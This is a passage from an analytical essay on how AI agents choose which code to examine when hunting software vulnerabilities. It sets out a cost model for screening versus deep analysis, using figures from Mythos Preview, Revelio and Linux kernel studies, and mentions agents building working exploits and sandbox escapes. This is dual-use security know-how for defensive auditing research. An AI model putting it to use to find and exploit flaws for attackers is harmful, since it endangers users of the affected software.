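This problem could also affect file ratings. A model can identify that a file handles user requests but may lack the information that only trusted administrators can send them. Carlini and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale doesn't separate the chance that a file contains a flaw from how much the flaw would matter.

### When a flaw causes no crash

AddressSanitizer can't confirm a logic flaw such as a login function that accepts a user without a password, because the program may run normally and make only valid memory accesses. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect way to validate findings when they search for logic flaws. Mythos Preview still found many of them, including ways to become an administrator without logging in.

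Based on the bug classes on Anthropic's dashboard, roughly 70% of the public CVE records from its search are for memory errors. Most of the rest are for flaws that allow attacks such as forging certificates, bypassing logins or hiding database commands in user input. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect those flaws, so it can't be the only reason for the high confirmation rate. The outside firms also reproduce each issue and decide whether it is a real bug.

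Some logic flaws have effects that are easy to observe. One of the radare2 reports described a file that could escape the program's sandbox, a mode meant to restrict what the program can do, and run commands on the computer. The report included such a file, so the maintainer could run it and see the effect. But to recognize this as a flaw, someone still has to know that the sandbox is meant to prevent it. In other cases, the intended rule may be unwritten, and Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

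Weak verification makes the first ranking more important. Suppose the verifier in the invented example wrongly confirmed 40% of false suspicions instead of 1%. The precision of the final reports would be 16% with random choice and 56% with the good ranking. So the excellent results for memory errors give little reason to expect equally reliable reports about logic flaws, especially if the files were chosen poorly.

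### What the file ratings contributed

Judging Anthropic's ratings requires knowing how many files agents searched at each rating and how many flaws they found there. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg totals combine files with different ratings, so they can't show whether agents found flaws more often in files rated 5 than in files rated 3. Agents also need to search low-rated files adequately, because if they stop before reaching them, there is no way to tell whether the ratings were right.

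If agents searched every file, then without any new runs one could compare how many flaws they would have found in the first 100 files in ranked order, random order or order of length. Sheng and colleagues' test without a priority order came close to this, but it also removed the grouping by feature.

Carlini and colleagues describe a similar selection among known flaws. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 from the Linux kernel, and it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. It then built working attacks for more than half of them. This suggests that the selection was sensible, but the model didn't try to exploit the other 60, so 40 flaws picked at random might have yielded nearly as many working attacks.

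Microsoft's published recall figures also don't measure the choice of where to look. InfoQ (2026) describes MDASH, the company's system of agents that scan code, debate the findings and try to exploit them. In Microsoft's own tests on two Windows components that had already been chosen, MDASH found 96% of past flaws in clfs.sys and 100% of those in tcpip.sys, which are impressive results for deep analysis.

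Carlini and colleagues consider it one of the main lessons of the FreeBSD search that agents can now examine essentially every important file, including those that people would skip, assuming someone has already checked them. If so, a ranking affects how soon agents find a flaw more than whether they find it. Agents still need some way to decide which files are important, but a rough rating may be enough.

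Where to look also matters less if flaws are common. radare2 has over a million lines of code, so the 372 reports work out to about one for every 2,700 lines. If its functions average 35 lines and each report concerns a different function, about 1.3% of the functions had a reported flaw. That is about 25 times the share with known flaws in the Linux version that Du and colleagues studied. The programs are very different, and many of the radare2 flaws may be minor. But these reports came after pancake had already fixed the bugs from an earlier AI search that year, so lists of known flaws can fall far short of the real number.

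People also helped direct the radare2 search, so the result can't be credited entirely to the model's choice of files. OSS Scanner lets maintainers suggest what to test and which inputs to treat as hostile, and pancake thinks a prompt written with the help of another model led Mythos Preview to some obscure parts of the code.

pancake then used the reports to search for more bugs. AI agents extracted the pattern behind a confirmed bug and looked for similar mistakes in a particular part of the program. One report could lead to four more bugs, and the original 372 eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Similarly, in Neuhaus and colleagues' Mozilla data, components with past security fixes were much more likely than others to need another.

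## What low precision costs an agent with a limited budget

When a ranking is imprecise, an agent spends most of its budget on functions that contain no flaw. How much this matters depends on how much of the budget each search step uses and how many flaws the program contains. A simple model quantifies the effect.

### A cost model for a two-step search

Suppose a program has N functions and screening costs s per function. The agent then runs deep analysis on the k highest-ranked functions, at a cost of a each. If precision at k is p, then k × p of those functions are vulnerable. Deep analysis confirms the flaw in a vulnerable function with probability q. This gives:

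expected finds = k × p × q

cost per find = (N × s + k × a) / (k × p × q)

Choosing functions at random requires no screening, and its precision is the base rate, b, so each find costs a / (b × q). Analysing every function costs the same per find, because the proportion of flawed functions is also the base rate, but it finds far more flaws in total and costs far more overall.

A ranking with a lift of L has a precision of L × b. Comparing its cost per find with that of random choice shows that screening saves money only if:

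N × s < (L − 1) × k × a

So if an agent has $10,000 to spend on deep analysis, a ranking with a lift of 1.5 is worth up to $5,000, and one with a lift of 21 is worth up to $200,000.

### What the two steps cost in practice

*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step search for memory errors in C and C++ projects and reports the cost of each step. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, goes through the source files and proposes possible flaws. The system, also called Revelio, filters the proposals, merges duplicates and ranks the rest. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tries to build an input that triggers each of the top-ranked flaws, and AddressSanitizer or a similar tool checks whether the input works.

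Revelio found 19 new vulnerabilities in seven projects that had already undergone five to eight years of fuzzing. Screening cost an average of $12 per project and deep analysis $31, for a total of about $300, or $16 per vulnerability. The count excludes bugs the researchers considered minor, including 16 null-pointer crashes.

They also varied how many proposals per project went on to deep analysis. These are the totals for ten benchmark projects, with the cost of each step calculated from its published share:

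| Proposals analysed per project | Screening | Deep analysis | Flaws found | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | $46 | $26 | 6 | $11.94 |
| Up to 5 | $46 | $63 | 17 | $6.42 |
| Up to 10 | $46 | $165 | 16 | $13.18 |

With one proposal per project, most of the money goes on screening, which costs the same however few flaws the agent finds. Going from five proposals to ten adds $102 of deep analysis, and the agent finds 16 flaws instead of 17. That drop is probably chance, since the ten highest-ranked proposals include the top five. Revelio was told which file contained the known flaw in these tests and ranked suspicions only within that file, so five isn't a general optimum.

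Using a cheaper model for deep analysis was counterproductive. When Haiku did both steps, Revelio found only three flaws, at $18.52 each, because Haiku rarely built a working input.

In a larger test on 100 projects, which again supplied the right file, Revelio found 69% of the known flaws and three general coding agents found between 31% and 53%. The cost per file ranged from about $2 to $16. These figures are rough estimates of q and a for an agent that already has the right file.

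Spending more doesn't reliably raise q. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 200 agent runs on similar tasks. Without added aids, an agent called OpenCode triggered a crash in all ten of its tasks for $8.58 in total, while Cybench, another agent using the same language model, succeeded in five for $49.34. Across all runs, the agents used 43.1% of the tokens to locate and understand code, and another 17.3% to reason about the flaw and how to trigger it.

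A good starting point could therefore make deep analysis cheaper as well as more productive, but the saving isn't guaranteed. When Lu and colleagues gave the agents ranked suspicions from Revelio's method, the Codex agent's successes rose from eight to ten and its costs from $21 to $25. The Cybench agent's costs nearly halved, but its successes fell from five to two. Each agent ran each task only once per set-up, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

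### A program the size of Linux

The Linux version that Du and colleagues used to test LEOPARD had 488,960 functions, 256 of them known to be vulnerable. UniXcoder, the small classifier trained on PrimeVul, caught 10.8% of vulnerable functions at a false positive rate of 0.5%. At those rates, it would flag about 2,470 Linux functions, about 28 of them vulnerable. Its precision would be 1.1%, or 21 times the base rate.

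REVA, the probe that reads a language model's internal state, had a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. It would flag about 195,600 functions, of which 154 would be vulnerable, a lift of only 1.5 over picking functions at random.

The table compares these with other ways to choose 1,000 functions for deep analysis. It assumes that deep analysis costs $10 per function and confirms 60% of the flaws in the functions it examines, and that the two models cost $0.001 per function to run. The agent picks at random from the functions each method flags or selects.

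| Functions analysed | Precision | Vulnerable functions reached | Expected finds | Total cost | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.3 | $10,000 | $31,800 |
| 1,000 flagged by REVA | 0.08% | 0.8 | 0.5 | $10,500 | $22,300 |
| 1,000 from LEOPARD's top 5% | 0.26% | 2.6 | 1.6 | $10,000 | $6,400 |
| 1,000 flagged by UniXcoder | 1.1% | 11 | 6.7 | $10,500 | $1,600 |
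| All 488,960 | 0.05% | 256 | 154 | $4.9 million | $31,800 |

An agent choosing functions at random would have a 73% chance of finding no vulnerabilities. With REVA's flags, that chance would fall to about 62%. UniXcoder's flags would be worth using even though 99 of every 100 functions the agent opened would contain no vulnerability.

Only LEOPARD's row uses a precision measured on Linux. UniXcoder's rates come from PrimeVul and may be worse on a whole program. REVA's false positive rate comes from fixed versions of vulnerable functions and is probably higher than its rate on ordinary code. If REVA flagged only 10% of ordinary Linux functions, its lift would be about 6, and 1,000 analyses would reach three vulnerable functions.

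The count of 256 is also far too low an estimate of all the flaws in Linux. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release rose from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000 in 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run that validated 948 kernel flaws that would each let a local user gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, including the patches. If ten times as many functions were vulnerable as in the example, every cost per find in the table would fall roughly tenfold, but the advantage of a good ranking over random choice would stay about the same.

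An expensive screening step can cost more than it saves. VulTriage, in which a model reasons in text about each function, had a lift of about 1.4 at the rates from its paired test and cost $13.30 per 1,000 functions. Screening Linux with it would cost $6,500. If $10,000 of deep analysis follows, a lift of 1.4 is worth only $4,000.

### Flaws lost at screening

Deep analysis can't find a flaw in a function the agent never opens, so the recall of the whole search is the recall of screening multiplied by q. With q at 60%, an agent that analysed all 2,470 functions UniXcoder flags would find 10.8% × 60% = 6.5% of the known flaws, or about 17. Perfect deep analysis would raise that to only 28, because the agent would still not open the other 228 vulnerable functions.

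An agent that analyzes every function REVA flags could find up to 60% of the flaws, far more than it could with UniXcoder's short list, but it would have to run 195,600 analyses. At $10 each, finding those 92 flaws would cost almost $2 million. UniXcoder's short list is the better choice on a budget of $10,000, but it is useless to someone who needs to find most of the flaws.

The product also shows which step to improve. Antaeus kept all 35 vulnerable functions when it selected code, then found about 17 of the flaws per run, so its losses came from deep analysis. Armillotta and colleagues report that in its largest project, the selection for access-control flaws reduced 29,128 functions to 124. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, the losses came earlier, because the system's filters and limits removed 57 of 75 known flaws before the model scored anything.

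Losses compound when filters are applied in sequence. Three filters that each keep 80% of the flaws keep only 51% together, if their mistakes are unrelated. *Look Here, Then Decide* tested sequences of filters on eight confirmed bugs and 301 false alarms from its early searches. The best sequence of two model judgements kept only three of the bugs. A simple program that checked for unsafe memory operations, followed by one question to a model, kept all eight and removed 56% of the false alarms. The researchers chose this design after seeing all eight bugs, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

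Pellew and Raza (2026) argue in *RealVuln* that recall should count for much more than precision, because an attacker needs only one missed flaw, whereas a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. They rank security scanners by F3, a version of F1 that weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. A scanner with 90% recall and 30% precision scores 75 out of 100, and one with 40% recall and 90% precision scores 42. The scanner that Pellew and Raza sell ranks first by F3 but below Claude Sonnet 4.6 by F1.

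That argument makes sense for a final report that people will read in full, but precision and recall don't conflict when an agent chooses a fixed number of functions, k. If the program has V vulnerable functions and precision at k is p, recall at k is k × p / V. Since k and V are fixed, raising precision at k raises recall by the same proportion. A false alarm in the top 1,000 takes a place that could have gone to a vulnerable function.

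### When to search everything

Let W be the value of a confirmed flaw to whoever is paying. The agent should analyse the next function on the list as long as the probability that it is vulnerable, times q, times W, exceeds the cost of the analysis.

In the Linux example, if W is $5,000 and each analysis costs $10, a function is worth analysing when its chance of being vulnerable is above 0.33%. The functions that UniXcoder flags are above this threshold, at 1.1%, but the rest of the kernel is below it, at 0.047%. If each analysis cost less than about $1.40, the rest would qualify too, and the agent should analyse every function.

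That threshold is high because UniXcoder misses so many vulnerable functions. After its 2,470 flagged functions are removed, the rest of the program has almost the same rate of vulnerable functions as before. If a ranking instead put 90% of the vulnerable functions in the top 5%, analysis would have to cost less than about 17 cents for the remaining 95% to be worth searching.

Better verifiers have a similar effect to lower prices. Suppose deep analysis wrongly reports a flaw in 40% of clean functions, and a person needs half an hour, at $100 an hour, to reject each report. This adds an average of $20 to the $10 cost of analysing a clean function. The agent should then analyse only functions with at least a 1% chance of being vulnerable, a minimum that UniXcoder's list barely meets. A verifier that lets through only 1% of the false reports cuts the extra cost to 20 cents and lowers the minimum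 chance to 0.34%.

Niels Provos, a security researcher writing for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argues that prices already favour frequent, broad audits. Investigating a moderately sized code base with his open-source system costs $30 to $150, depending on the Claude model, and uses about 10 million tokens. But reading the 40 million lines of the current Linux kernel once would take 400 million tokens, at 10 tokens per line.

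Revelio's costs don't scale simply with program size either. Hou and colleagues spent $14 screening DNSMasq, which has 25,000 lines of code, and $12 screening Poppler, which has 911,000. The model read about five tokens per line of Poppler, too few to cover all the code even once. Revelio skips test code, and the line count may include other files it doesn't scan.

Studies of other tasks also suggest that priorities matter most when the budget is small. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) tested ways to explore a code base and map the dependencies between its parts. With a budget of 10, a method that opened configuration-related files first scored 0.175, and random exploration scored 0.056. With a budget of 25, the two methods scored 0.626 and 0.632. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) searched for failures of AI systems. With 6% of the available trials, a method that learned where to test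 achieved 86% of the best possible result, while spreading the trials evenly achieved 25%. With 85% of the trials, the two methods achieved nearly 100% and about 82%.

Ranking still matters when time is short. If each analysis takes an hour and 100 agents work in parallel, analyzing all 488,960 Linux functions takes 204 days, while analyzing the top 1,000 takes 10 hours. Even if the search will eventually cover every function, a good ranking lets developers start fixing flaws sooner.

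Set-up work is another reason to choose carefully. Revelio needs a program that it can build and that already has test programs to feed it inputs. In Provos's first test, on OpenBSD, the agent identified a known bug but couldn't start the operating system inside its restricted environment, so it had no proof. The system now begins with a small test of a single function and sets up a full virtual machine only when it needs one. When preparing a module for testing takes more work than analysing a function in it, the agent needs to rank modules as well as functions.

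Without a verifier, people have to check the reports. Antaeus, which searches for logic flaws, made about 100 reports for each known flaw it found. At half an hour per report, that is 50 hours of reading for each known flaw, although some of the other reports may have described real flaws too.

### Spreading effort across the code

The model counts vulnerable functions, but ten of them may contain the same mistake or depend on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose the ten highest-ranked functions all rely on one length check, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. Analysing all ten gives the agent a 5% chance of finding one flaw, or 0.05 flaws on average. Ten unrelated functions, each with a 3% chance of being vulnerable, rank lower but contain 0.3 flaws on average, six times as many.

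A ranking based on past flaws is especially likely to concentrate on a few kinds of code. Kawakoya and colleagues classified 172 past cases and found that 42% were in parsers, and that five combinations of file role, function role and data type covered 36%. This is a good reason to begin with parsers, but an agent following such a ranking could use up its budget on them before it opened anything else.

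Agents can concentrate their effort too much even without a ranking. In an example from *R³-Bench* (2026), a model had seven actions to divide among six programming problems and spent six actions on the first two problems. When the researchers added a rule that made it try every problem, it solved two more. This is a single example from another task, but an agent reading a large program must also choose between pursuing one suspicion and moving on.

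Limiting effort per project or module can also exclude real flaws. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, the limit on candidates per project removed 11 of the 29 known flaws that the filters had flagged. A more flexible approach is to analyse one function from each group of similar ones, then return to a group if the first analysis confirms a flaw. In work on radare2, pancake took the second step, using each confirmed bug to search for similar ones nearby. Revelio avoids some repetition by merging proposals that a model judges to have the same root cause.

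Choosing the right project can matter as much as choosing the right functions within it. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, 20% of the high-scoring leads from little-fuzzed projects survived a first review, compared with 4 to 12% from the most widely used projects, many of which people had already tested heavily. The model's scores didn't help with choosing between projects, because the model saw only the code of each function.

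An agent can also learn how to divide its effort. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) say in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* that many audits fail because of poor method, such as searching the wrong attack surface (the parts of a program an attacker can reach). In their system, EvoHunt, one agent audits projects with known flaws, a second scores the results, and a third rewrites the audit instructions. The instructions can cover which attack surface to inspect first and when to stop searching and start testing.

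The study tested the instructions on 371 flaws published after the ones used to develop the instructions. A Codex agent running GPT-5.4 produced working exploits for 4 of the 371 flaws without the instructions and 23 with them. The best agent, running GLM-5.1, identified 11.3% of the flaws. The study doesn't separate advice about where to look from advice about how to test a suspicion, so the value of better budget allocation alone is unknown.
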